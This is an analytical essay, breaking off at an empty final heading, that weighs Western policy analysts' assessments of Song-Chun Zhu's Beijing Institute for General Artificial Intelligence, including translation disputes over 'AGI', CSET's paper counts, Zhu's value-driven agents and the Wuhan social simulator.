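# Western policy analysts on Song-Chun Zhu and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

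## Who Song-Chun Zhu is, what BIGAI does and who has assessed it

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a state-backed Chinese research institute. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had spent 28 years in the United States, founded it in 2020 and directs it. Many English-language studies call him Zhu Songchun, following Chinese name order. BIGAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. Zhu does not expect to reach AGI by building ever larger language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

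Western analysts disagree about BIGAI's place in China's AI strategy. Some see it as the core of a state drive for AGI. Johnson (2025), in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls BIGAI a "flagship hub" and AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners. Others would see one well-funded institute with an unusual theory, in a country whose government mostly wants AI used in the economy. This more modest view usually comes from people writing about Chinese AI policy as a whole. The Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote under the headline *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, and a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, run from Stanford, argued in 2025 that Beijing thinks it can beat the United States through adoption "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". Both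 writers could be right about Beijing's priorities while Zhu pursues AGI in earnest with public money. Judgements about the institute and the state therefore need separate evidence, but the analysts do not always distinguish the two.

### Zhu's career and his theory

Zhu was born in the late 1960s near Ezhou, in Hubei province, and studied computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China. According to Che's (2025) Guardian profile, *‘I have to do it’*, he read *Vision* there, a book by the British neuroscientist David Marr, who had described human sight mathematically, and decided he wanted to find a "theory of everything" for the mind. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 under the mathematician David Mumford. After short posts at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State, he moved in 2002 to UCLA, where he became a full professor in 2006 and received Pentagon funding for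 some of his research. His field was computer vision, the branch of AI that gets machines to interpret images. The CV on Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu* page lists the 2003 Marr Prize, then among the highest honours in that field.

In August 2020 Zhu surprised his colleagues by moving back to China, where he took charge of BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Since 2023 he has also sat on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members submit proposals but do not make law. Mark Nitzberg, a friend from Harvard, told Che that he had warned Zhu he might become a "vector" for Chinese dominance in AI. As Nitzberg remembers their private conversation, Zhu replied that Beijing was offering resources he could never get in America, and that this was his one chance to build the system he had in mind. Zhu's reasons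 for moving were therefore not necessarily the state's reasons for funding him.

Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task" and means it as the reverse of how language models work. A language model trains on trillions of word fragments for the simple task of predicting what comes next. Zhu wants a system that learns many different tasks from little data and can reason its way to a goal from few clues. He also wants it to be "value-driven". In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview for the state-run financial outlet Economic View, Yuan (2025) reports that Zhu requires such an AI to be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act from its own values instead of being driven by data.

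BIGAI's simulated child, Tong Tong, is an agent that lives in a virtual home. An agent is a program that acts in an environment. Zhu's group uses the term "embodiment" for this approach, in which the AI is supposed to learn by acting in a physical or simulated world. DailyAI gives the example of a crooked picture frame, which Tong Tong straightens without being asked, whereas an ordinary chatbot would wait for a request. On Zhu's account, the agent starts with some built-in preference for an orderly room, detects that the room doesn't match it, and makes correcting the mismatch its task. According to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, Tong Tong behaves like a child of three or four. But both outlets relied on a video that BIGAI made, and the video cannot show how many tasks the agent would find in a room its makers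 had not prepared.

### The assessors

Most of the detailed English-language work on BIGAI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre that Georgetown University set up in 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote or co-wrote nearly all of it. Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis, and Chang is CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology. They published a profile of BIGAI in May 2023, a brief on Chinese critics of language models in January 2025 and another on AI in the city of Wuhan that May. The last of these, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), repeats a "standing plea" for the United States and its allies to spend serious resources on tracking Chinese technology. This may well be good advice,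 but it calls for more of the work that Hannas and Chang themselves do, and it is easier to argue for if programs like BIGAI matter.

Nobody else has looked at the institute as closely. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translates and comments on Chinese policy debates, included Zhu in *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, its round-up of proposals from the annual political meetings of March 2023. The round-up covers him as one of several delegates and describes him as "cheering for an AGI moonshot". A year later, ChinaTalk's *Two Sessions on AI* found that only a handful of delegates mentioned AGI research. Recode China AI, Peng's newsletter on Chinese companies and their models, featured Zhu in March 2025 as a scientist warning that China's AI scene was chaotic.

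The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, studies Party and government documents, and Johnson presents BIGAI as part of central planning. The Centre for the Governance of AI works on AI policy more broadly. Heide's 2023 analysis for the centre, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, examines two Beijing city documents and does not mention BIGAI. Heide's example of an advanced institute in the capital is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate body with a similar name.

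Among journalists, Che stands out for visiting Zhu in Beijing and interviewing people who knew him in America. Other press coverage adds less than its volume suggests. The Washington Times (2025) relied on Hannas for analysis when it reported that China had begun testing its ideas about how to reach AGI first, so the article should not count as a second opinion on CSET's findings.

### What open-source analysis can see

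CSET uses open-source analysis, which is intelligence-style assessment based only on public material such as websites, speeches, papers and job notices. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) chose which Chinese organisations to list by looking at professional standing, accomplishments, published research and "declarations of intent" on Chinese websites they judged reliable. The method is good at establishing who works where, what they publish and how they describe their goals, especially to officials. Much of this information exists only in Chinese, and few people outside China had compiled it.

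Public material gives much less evidence of whether a system works outside the demonstration, or whether the officials who hear a speech believe it, and it leaves out unpublished research. Hannas and colleagues concede that they may have missed some transformative development "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". Relying on public material also biases the analysis towards institutes that talk openly about their goals. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as unique among Chinese labs for its "open embrace" of AGI as its sole mission. With its goal in its name and a director who gives many speeches, BIGAI is about the easiest institute to study this way. A quieter laboratory with the same goal would look less important than it was.

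Another problem is that much of the source material is Chinese state media. The China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, reviewed coverage of a new model from the company Zhipu AI and found that none of the reporters had tested it. It considers the purpose of such coverage to be promotion. By contrast, Zhu described six celebrated Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu, as high-risk, overvalued and so far unprofitable. Analysts can be fairly confident when this press reports that an event took place or that an official made a statement, but they need other evidence for claims about what a machine can do.

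### One Chinese term, three English ones

The institute's name contains the phrase that gives translators the most trouble, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), which puts a word for "general" or "general-purpose" in front of the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Heide notes that it appears in English as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. To an English reader, AGI suggests a machine equal to a person, whereas general-purpose AI may just be software that can do many jobs, which was already a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023.

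CSET has used all three. In their 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and too bound up with the human mind. They thought Chinese word order had solved the problem, perhaps by accident, because "general" describes the artificial intelligence and the phrase therefore makes no claim about a human-style "general intelligence". Ten months later, the CSET profile stated that BIGAI "aims openly" at AGI. The January 2025 brief *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues) went back to "general artificial intelligence". According to its second endnote, "AGI" has historically been associated with features of biological minds, such as emotion and consciousness, which a general AI may or may not need. Hannas and colleagues used "AGI" again in the Wuhan brief of May 2025.

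Hannas and Chang have since called the matter a distraction. In an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they report that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They add that Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposed the Chinese term for the concept Goertzel was popularising in English. "So, let's put that issue to rest," they conclude. This is good evidence that the two terms are used together, but weaker evidence of what any given writer means, because people use "AGI" loosely in English too.

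CSET's translators chose "general purpose AI" for their English version of Yuan's interview. They explained in a note that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, not one that resembles human cognition. The endnote in the January brief instead concerns the connotations of an English word. Hannas and colleagues' preferred term avoids that word's overtones of emotion and consciousness, but they still define it as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. Readers of the translated interview may well miss both the overtones and the comparison with humans.

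The choice of translation changes the meaning of one of Zhu's sentences. In CSET's version, he says that "China is fully capable of seizing the initiative in the era of general AI", where "general AI" is the translators' shorthand for "general purpose AI". Read that way, the sentence is an ordinary industrial-policy claim that a versatile technology has arrived and China can lead in it. If the term is translated as "AGI", Zhu is predicting that China can take the lead in building machines that match people. The translators were less cautious with the headline, which begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in English. The Chinese headline refers to technological competition but does not contain the phrase "race to".

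For Zhu, "AGI" looks like the better translation. In the same interview he says he wants general AI to align with human logical thinking, and he presents a test for it, the Tong Test, modelled on developmental tests for human infants. Two of his co-authored papers in the January brief's bibliography have "Artificial General Intelligence" in their English titles. The translators may be right about most Chinese writers but wrong about Zhu. State media reports on his remarks at the March 2024 political meetings do not settle the question, since CGTN (2024) wrote "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and the Global Times wrote "General Artificial Intelligence".

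An analyst who writes "AGI" for both Zhu's speeches and official plans implies a common goal that the Chinese wording alone does not establish. In May 2023 Beijing's city government called for exploring new paths "for general artificial intelligence", as Hannas and colleagues translate it, or "toward AGI", in Johnson's translation. The same document refers to "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", so it applies the term to a kind of software already on sale. According to Heide, the state-run Economic Daily defined the term as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" when explaining a Politburo statement from that April. The definition makes no comparison to human ability. The translation was disputed again in 2026, over the new Five-Year Plan. A commenter on a LessWrong post titled *China declares AGI development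 to be a part of 5-year plan* objected that "general-purpose" was the better reading, but then granted that the phrase was "genuinely ambiguous".

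## What CSET found in BIGAI's documents and in Chinese research papers

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean something much more ordinary, so BIGAI's name and Zhu's speeches are weak evidence of what its scientists do. CSET looked further in two studies published in 2023. The May study described how BIGAI was organised and who worked there, and the July study examined what Chinese scientists had published.

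Both built on the July 2022 study, in which Hannas and colleagues compiled a "seed list" of some 30 Chinese organisations, sorted by three routes to general AI: mainstream computing, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces. BIGAI got a single paragraph under mainstream computing, the heading for "compute-intensive" methods that rely on big data. This was an odd place for it because Zhu prefers small data, as an endnote acknowledges. Hannas and colleagues thought BIGAI mattered because of its scale and because it was the first state AI facility with AGI in its name. They predicted that others would copy it, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces.

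### The May 2023 profile

For CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, Chang and Hannas used public material on the institute's goals, organisation, methods and staff. CSET reports that BIGAI had recruited some 30 top scientists who had studied at leading American and British research universities, several of them under US government programs. It also reports that BIGAI had "a physical plant for a staff of 1,000". A year earlier, Hannas and colleagues had reported plans for a thousand researchers. Both figures indicate how large an institute BIGAI's backers wanted, not how many people it employed.

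CSET calls BIGAI state-backed, and BIGAI's own brochure supports that description. When Zhu returned in 2020, the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* reported that he would help set up a new institute with the authorities. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward General AI", 2026) credits Beijing's city government and Party committee with guidance and support, and the national science and education ministries with further help. CSET used an edition from late 2022. BIGAI has reason to advertise official support, but it is unlikely to have invented these sponsors in a public brochure. The 2026 edition also uses foreign attention as publicity, listing a July 2025 report by an unnamed American think tank alongside coverage in Science and the Guardian.

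CSET describes BIGAI as "amalgamated operationally" with the AI centres of Peking and Tsinghua universities and with other institutes in the capital, whereas BIGAI's *About Us* page uses the weaker phrase "affiliated with". The arrangements described in BIGAI's brochure come close to CSET's description. Zhu runs BIGAI and both the AI institute and the school of intelligence science at Peking University, and he holds a chair at Tsinghua. University professors pursue their own ideas with graduate students, and BIGAI builds the large systems that combine the results.

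The institutions also share students. In 2021 the two universities started special undergraduate classes in AGI, which had admitted 252 students by 2023, according to Huanqiu's article *聚焦“通班”*. Each student in a doctoral programme that began in 2023 has one supervisor at BIGAI and another at a university, and some of the students are from outside Beijing. These overlaps support CSET's account of a merged operation. They also mean that many people, and therefore many papers, belong to two institutions, which complicates CSET's counts.

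CSET concluded that Zhu's earlier research, his professional network and his openness to other methods "lend credibility to the project". This seems right about whether BIGAI is serious, because someone with Zhu's record can recruit good people and knows where current AI falls short. But his distinguished career in computer vision is only modest evidence that his theory of general intelligence is correct. CSET also thought that BIGAI "in principle" put China on the same footing as the United States and Britain, where companies were pursuing AGI. That is true if it means only that China, too, had a declared AGI project with capable staff, but a profile of goals and staffing isn't enough to compare what the projects have achieved.

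### The National Key Laboratory

In October 2022 BIGAI gained national status as host of a laboratory that CSET's July 2023 study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, calls China's only "National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence". The science ministry has to approve such laboratories, so this status is better evidence of central government support than a mention in a speech.

BIGAI describes the laboratory as a joint project with Peking University, dates its creation to 2023 and gives it a longer name, the National Key Laboratory of *Cross-media* General AI. "Cross-media" refers to combining sight, sound and language. The 2023 date may refer to the formal opening, since Peking University's *National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was online by December 2022. The university said the laboratory would work on unified theories of intelligence, large test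 platforms, and operating systems and programming languages for AGI.

The laboratory's publicised results cover a wider range of subjects. Peking University's *科研成果* page lists the laboratory's research news. According to one headline from 2024, a system from Zhu's team outscored people with high IQs on an intelligence test after learning from few examples. Other headlines concern tests of large language models, a method for solving the Schrödinger equation of quantum physics, and the evolution of patterns on ancient painted pottery. The ministry evidently approved a laboratory with AGI in its title, but many of the laboratory's scientists kept doing the varied work of a strong university department.

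### How CSET chose 850 papers

The July study was an attempt to check what Chinese scientists claimed about AGI against what they published. CSET used a method with eight steps:

1. Write search terms in Chinese and English that cover the field.
2. Run them on the internet and in collections of academic journals.
3. Have experts narrow down the results.
4. Use details of the chosen papers, such as authors and funding codes, to search again.
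5. Merge the collections and standardise the names of people and institutions.
6. Have experts assess the papers' content and quality.
7. Identify the main scientists and institutions.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is going.

CSET drew its search terms from twelve topics it considered obstacles to AGI, including memory, perception, embodiment, awareness and "sensemaking", which covers reasoning and common sense. The search also covered language models, though they were not a focus, so the collection was not a survey of Zhu's approach in particular.

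The first searches found about 500 documents. To decide which to follow up, CSET gave each paper two points for an expert's approval and one each for a highly ranked journal, a national funder, frequent citation and frequent downloads. A paper needed three points. CSET then looked up other work by these papers' authors, which added about 130 items and, after some pruning, brought the total to 506. CSET ran more searches, some starting from leading scientists in its earlier studies or from papers featured on Chinese institutes' websites. The final collection held 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

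This is a sensible way to find relevant work in a field with no clear boundary, but it tends to favour people the searcher already knows about, and CSET makes too much of some of the results. Of 20 organisations CSET had selected in 2022, 17 appeared in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. CSET thinks this affirms "the validity of the earlier selections". But it had searched for scientists it had already identified, so it was bound to find many papers from the places where they worked.

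CSET also acknowledges that governments keep strategic research secret and that its team couldn't read Chinese theses, whose titles suggested that a higher proportion might be relevant. Outsiders can inspect the spreadsheet and check whether each of the 850 papers belongs in the collection, but they can't repeat the selection because it rested on expert opinion "that cannot be reproduced externally".

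### Whether the papers show work towards AGI

CSET's main conclusion was that China is actively researching general AI, and that its claims to be doing so are "genuine and must be taken seriously". CSET found papers on all twelve topics, plus 61 that discuss AGI without tackling any specific problem. Those 61, about 7% of the collection, are the clearest sign that Chinese academics were interested in AGI as such. The rest are harder to interpret. A method for recognising objects from a handful of examples may be a step towards AGI, but its inventors may have wanted it only for inspecting parts in a factory. CSET refers to work that leads "by design or default" to AGI, and a paper that does so only by default is little evidence of anyone's intentions.

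Even so, the study shows that Chinese scientists were doing substantial research on problems that anyone building human-like AGI would have to solve, so the talk of AGI had some research behind it. But the 850 papers don't measure China's commitment to AGI or the share of Chinese AI research aimed at it. CSET excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and drones, and it warns that the collection is not meant to represent Chinese AI research in general.

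The 850 studies CSET collected cannot show how China compares with other countries, because CSET did not collect American or European papers by the same rules. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* nevertheless reported that the studies put China at the forefront of the field. CSET's one-page *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* also overstates the evidence when it says the papers confirm earlier findings that China's pursuit of more general AI is "a matter of state policy". Papers can show that scientists study a subject, but finding out whether the state told them to requires looking at plans, budgets and grant conditions.

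The papers don't establish how close China was to AGI. CSET judged their "exploratory depth" good enough to show a genuine effort, but it didn't test any system. It also conceded that imitating human cognition, the route to AGI it had assumed, might not be the fastest or most likely one.

CSET also concluded that the research draws on a broad base of talent. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, of whom CSET recorded about 1,760, usually three per paper. Only 245 of those recorded appear on two or more papers, and the other 86% or so appear on one. But a student who contributed to one paper on computer memory is not necessarily part of a national push for AGI. Ten scientists had seven or more papers, including Yang Yaodong, who worked at both BIGAI and Peking University. Zhu is not among the ten.

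CSET also concluded that foreign contributions support Chinese research without driving it. Sixty-six papers listed an American affiliation and 18 a British one. Foreign locations total 122, or at most 14% of the collection. Zhu's influence shows in the figures for UCLA, where he had run a research centre for 18 years. UCLA scientists accounted for what CSET calls an "astronomical" 28 claims of affiliation, while no other foreign institution had more than six. CSET's conclusion may well be correct, but the test was lenient. CSET had collected papers by scientists with Chinese affiliations, so Chinese institutions were always going to dominate. Affiliations also record where people work, not where they trained. The 30 or so BIGAI scientists educated in America and Britain would therefore count as wholly Chinese if they listed only Chinese institutions.

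### Beijing's "70 percent" and BIGAI's 39 papers

CSET also concluded that Chinese AGI research is most concentrated around Beijing. It ranked institutions by how many papers named them, and credited five in Beijing with 587 papers, "or 70 percent" of the collection. BIGAI came ninth in the full ranking, behind universities in Hangzhou, Suzhou, Nanjing and Xi'an.

| Institution | Papers | Share of 850 |
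|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 | 18.0% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, Institute of Automation | 152 | 17.9% |
| Tsinghua University | 139 | 16.4% |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 | 12.2% |
| BIGAI | 39 | 4.6% |
| Sum | 587 | 69.1% |

The sum is right, but it equals the share of papers only if no paper names more than one of these institutions. Suppose there are ten papers. Peking University is named on five and BIGAI on three, and all three BIGAI papers are joint work with Peking University. Adding the totals gives eight papers, or 80%, but only five different papers name either institution, so the true share is 50%.

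CSET must have counted joint papers more than once, because the twelve institutions in its full ranking have 883 papers between them and the whole collection has only 850. Its average of 3.9 papers for each of 370 Chinese institutions also works out to about 1,443 credits to institutions, or 1.7 per paper. CSET recorded up to two affiliations for each author, so even a paper by one person could count twice.

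Some papers almost certainly named more than one of the five institutions. Yang belonged to both BIGAI and Peking University, and Xu Bo, another of the ten most frequent authors, directed the Institute of Automation while serving as a dean at the Academy's university. The five institutions' true share of papers must be between 18%, if every paper from the other four also named Peking University, and 69%, if there was no overlap. Neither extreme is likely. The five hold about 41% of the 1,443 credits. This is not their share of papers either, but the credits of all institutions do add up to 100%. The conclusion about Beijing still holds, since the top four institutions are all there, but the "70 percent" figure does not.

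BIGAI's 39 papers make up under 5% of the collection, but the institute existed for only a little over two of the five years covered. It averaged roughly 17 papers a year, against about 31 for Peking University and 12 for Zhejiang University, which ranked fifth by total papers. On a yearly basis, BIGAI would rank fifth. This somewhat overstates BIGAI's position, because the collection leans towards later years. On the other hand, the count may miss some of its work, because CSET went through the proceedings of only two big English-language conferences, neither of them devoted to computer vision, where Zhu's group had its roots. Some of the 39 papers may also be largely the work of university laboratories whose members listed BIGAI as a second affiliation. The count is good evidence that BIGAI was doing real research soon after it opened, but it does not support the idea that most Chinese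 work on AGI went on there.

### CSET's case for a national program

CSET uses much of the July study to demonstrate its method, and calls the study a "one-shot" local effort for which it seeks lasting sponsorship. It wants the United States to set up a national program in which professional analysts in government, universities and policy institutes would follow foreign science through public sources. It would also like more contact with Chinese AGI researchers, including on safety, and warns both countries against closing their journals. CSET argues that if neither country can see what the other is doing, each will assume the worst and turn to spying. Its example is the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist.

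Hannas and colleagues had made a similar case in 2022, when they proposed a "watchboard" to alert officials to signs of progress in Chinese AI. They hoped that good data would guard against hype as well as surprise. One reason they gave for starting with China was that "China topics draw the most attention" and so are more likely to get funding. To guard against hype, a program will need comparable figures for other countries, or its counts will lead to more headlines like Ynetnews'. CSET acknowledged that a comparison of Chinese efforts with those elsewhere "would be a useful exercise".

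## What CSET read in Zhu's critique of language models and in the Wuhan project

CSET studied BIGAI's staff and papers in 2023. In their briefs of January and May 2025, Hannas and colleagues examined Zhu's theory and a computer model of Wuhan's social life based on that theory.

### Ten sceptics and 24 papers

In the January brief, Hannas and colleagues reviewed criticism of language models by prominent scientists outside China, then public statements by ten senior Chinese scientists. All ten found fault with language models, but they disagreed about the remedy. Zeng Yi, who builds brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, insisted that AI has to mirror the structure of the human brain. Tang Jie, founder of the language-model company Zhipu, expected further progress from making models bigger, which he said "still has a long way to go," but he did not expect it to guarantee general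 AI. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming wanted to develop language models into more general AI by letting them interact with an environment.

Zhu was one of the harshest critics of language models. He likened China's achievements in the field to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He said the models are "inherently uninterpretable", may leak data, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He also said they have no "cognitive architecture", a designed arrangement of parts for perceiving, remembering and deciding, and he did not believe that making them larger would give them one.

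Hannas and colleagues concluded that "an influential part of China's AI community" shares Western critics' doubts and is looking for other routes. The statements support this but don't show how large that part is, because Hannas and colleagues don't explain how they chose the ten and quote no Chinese scientist who expects language models to be enough. People can also have such doubts and still build the models. In January 2026 Tang's company co-hosted a summit in Beijing where, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he spoke alongside leaders from Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, which make rival large models.

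To check the statements against research, Hannas and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic, and had an expert pick 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on the models' defects. Because these were chosen as examples, they cannot show how common such work is. Zhu's name appears on at least six of the 24, and ten list BIGAI as an affiliation, so a good deal of the evidence for widespread scepticism comes from Zhu's own circle. Judging by their titles, several of the others describe ways to get more out of language models, such as cheaper fine-tuning or better prompts, and may have been attempts to rescue the approach.

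### What Zhu wants values to do

CSET reads Zhu's argument as bearing on how machines learn, how people keep them safe and how the Party keeps control of them. The part about learning is closest to his research. Zhu argues that a language model lacks the motive to find things out that leads a child to drop a cup and see what happens. He thinks an AI needs built-in values to give it such motives and will never become general without them.

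Zhu's argument about safety starts from how developers now correct language models. They train a model on people's ratings of its answers and hope the training carries over to new questions. Hannas and colleagues see no guarantee that it will, and cite a study in which the same model handled the same moral dilemma differently in different languages. Zhu would instead have the machine act on values that its users share. He wrote in 2023 that "the core of trust between people is value identity."

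This idea is attractive, but Hannas and colleagues don't ask whether it would work in situations its designers hadn't foreseen, a question they do ask about fine-tuning. Built-in values can also be badly chosen. An agent that values a tidy room might throw away somebody's notes, and one that sets its own tasks will have more chances to make such mistakes than one that waits for instructions.

BIGAI designed the Tong Test to measure both abilities and values. Peng Yujia, Zhu and others described it in the journal Engineering in 2024. Testers put an agent in changing physical and social situations, whereas an ordinary exam for language models only grades their answers. According to Hannas and colleagues, the testers assess vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as whether the agent keeps to its values. The test divides these values into five dimensions, which are basic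 and advanced values concerning the agent itself, basic and advanced values concerning its social life, and "group value". The names suggest a progression from the agent's own needs to its dealings with others and then to the interests of a group. Hannas and colleagues don't report how any machine scored.

### Whose values they are

The political part of CSET's reading is the most striking and the least supported. According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu also has an answer to the ruling elite's fear that large models will undermine the regime. They say his kind of AI, "driven by socialist Party values", would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever", but they cite no source for this. In the passages they quote, Zhu says that an AI must understand human values before anyone can rely on it in areas important to the "national economy and people's livelihood", but he does not mention the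 Party. They also summarize his safety proposal as matching the AI's values to those "of its users", who need not share the Party's.

The claim had become firmer by May, when Hannas and colleagues described AI "imbued with the Chinese Communist Party's pre-defined values" in the summary of the Wuhan brief. The main text repeats the claim, with an endnote citing the January brief and the Tong Test paper. But the January brief's version was an inference with no source, and none of the test's five dimensions refers to a party or an ideology.

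When BIGAI's people say where the values should come from, they usually name Chinese tradition. In its brochure, BIGAI bases them on Chinese thought and describes Chinese ethics as closer than others to the ultimate social ethics of human civilisation. *Making Mathematical Models for the Humanities*, an article that uses BIGAI's slogan about giving machines a "heart", equates an AI's value system with the innate moral knowledge described by the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. Zhu himself cited Wang's school in a March 2025 feature in *Science*, which BIGAI reproduced in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*.

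None of this is politically neutral. The article on the humanities proposes that Chinese philosophy, once put into mathematical form, should guide "social governance". The brochure's talk of a worldview, values and an outlook on life is also standard vocabulary in Chinese political education. Officials could plausibly decide what "group value" means. That is a reasonable worry, but Hannas and colleagues present it as a description of the system.

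They could have made a better case from regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which they cite for another purpose, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Any AI that BIGAI released to the public would presumably face similar requirements, regardless of Zhu's theory. But the rules also cover language models, and Chinese companies have released many of them. The Party might prefer an AI whose values it could inspect, but it has let the industry grow without one.

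### The Wuhan institute and its simulator

Hannas and colleagues describe two projects in Wuhan's East Lake high-tech zone, also known as Optics Valley. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced the first, which aims to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. The second belongs to the Peking University–Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in November 2022. Its executive director is Wu Zhiqiang, formerly an engineering professor in Ohio, and Zhu is chief scientist. In October 2024, the institute released version 1.0 of its "large-scale social simulator".

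The fullest account of the software is in another Science feature, which the Peking University–Wuhan institute reproduced in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). The simulator models about 518 square kilometres of Optics Valley using anonymised data on its 1.18 million people. Its agents represent citizens, organisations such as companies and schools, and government bodies. Each has a way of thinking, a set of abilities and its own motives. The researchers watch what patterns emerge across the district as the agents interact.

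Suppose planners wanted to know what would happen if they closed a school. Each simulated parent would decide whether to move house, drive further or complain, and the software would add up the effects on traffic and housing. Social scientists might want such a tool because the planners could then run the same year again with the school open, which nobody can do in a real city. Its usefulness depends on whether the simulated parents decide as real ones would, and the institute's account includes no comparison between the simulator's forecasts and later events.

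The simulator's designers have been open about wanting governments to use it. At the launch, Zhu described "social governance through early warning and analysis" and listed managing very large cities and monitoring population flows as uses. The Global Times mentioned public safety and the prevention of school bullying in its headline. Chen Shuo, who runs BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that the simulator could help decision-makers by showing the long-term effects of different social policies.

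### From a simulator to social control

Hannas and colleagues expect the Wuhan projects to produce much more than a planning tool. They write that the projects are intended to "supervise social interaction" while giving the AI opportunities to become more intelligent, until it develops into AGI. They find it "difficult to imagine" a result compatible with Western freedom of choice and expression.

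The fear is well founded, given the uses that Zhu and his colleagues advertise. Hannas and colleagues also point to a related simulator at Tsinghua University, which its makers used to study how inflammatory messages spread. A good model of public anger would be useful to a government that wanted to stop protests, even if the model's data contained no names.

But to govern people, a simulator that answers "what if" questions would also need current information about them, and either the power to act or officials who routinely did what it recommended. Hannas and colleagues don't document any of these. The endnote for their statement that the AI is intended to "optimize human behavior and learn from it" quotes a remark by Zhu about the "symbiosis" between his approach and large models. Zhu was talking about two kinds of software, not about an AI and the people it governs.

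The evidence of national backing is similarly indirect. Hannas and colleagues say that a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, "confirmed" state support for the simulator. The passage they quote calls for realistic simulations based on physical principles, as a foundation for research on complex systems and decision-making. It doesn't mention Wuhan or simulating a population.

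They also argue that the Academy's industrial project grew into a program for governing the whole city, and that BIGAI's rise and Zhu's influence "almost certainly" catalysed the change. The only source for this is Chang and Hannas's own 2023 profile of BIGAI, published 17 months before the launch event where, in their account, the two Wuhan projects came together. The profile could show that Zhu was influential in Beijing, but not why the Academy or Huawei later changed course, if they did. Hannas and colleagues do establish that Zhu is the Wuhan institute's chief scientist, that the simulator follows his theory and that the head of a BIGAI laboratory has presented it in public. These facts support the smaller claim that BIGAI is important to the simulator.

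Zhu writes that the simulator is "neither a 'city brain' nor a 'city digital twin'" but a general-purpose agent on the scale of a society. City brains are platforms that help run Chinese cities by pooling data from traffic sensors, cameras and public services. Hannas and colleagues think Zhu "downplays" a connection that is "hard to ignore". His denial isn't very reassuring, since a general-purpose agent for a whole society sounds more ambitious than a city brain, and Chen said the simulator uses "digital twin technology". But shared technology does not show that Wuhan's cameras feed the simulator or that the police use it.

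### The simulator since May 2025

Later accounts describe something closer to a research project than to the system in the Wuhan brief. The brief's summary describes developers "deploying" a simulator that extends AI's reach to "all aspects of daily life". In the Science feature of September 2025, the Wuhan institute describes the simulator as working at the community and city level, limited to one urban area. Optics Valley is a place to test how AI agents could "eventually support" complex decisions. The feature is enthusiastic throughout and quotes only Zhu and a scientist who works with him. If Wuhan's government had already used the simulator to help make a decision, the feature would have been a natural place to mention it.

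By then the team had opened one related product to the public, a virtual-reality hall where visitors walk through the history of civilisation with AI companions. The institute also planned to extend the simulation to whole civilisations and to let foreign researchers use it. If foreign researchers do get access, they will be able to check much of what outsiders can now only guess.

The Tsinghua simulator, AgentSociety, has developed in a way that only partly fits CSET's argument. Hannas and colleagues treated it as a continuation of the work on the Wuhan simulator and a sign that a national effort would follow. *Large-Scale Social Simulators* (2026) presents AgentSociety as the leading example of a social simulator that runs on large language models. Its potential uses include testing policies in advance, simulating how public opinion will develop and helping to run cities. The paper predicts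 that such simulators will turn from research tools into working infrastructure. These developments strengthen the worry about political uses, but they weaken the idea that the simulators are an alternative to language models, because AgentSociety uses language models to simulate citizens.

### CSET's forecast and the results of 2026

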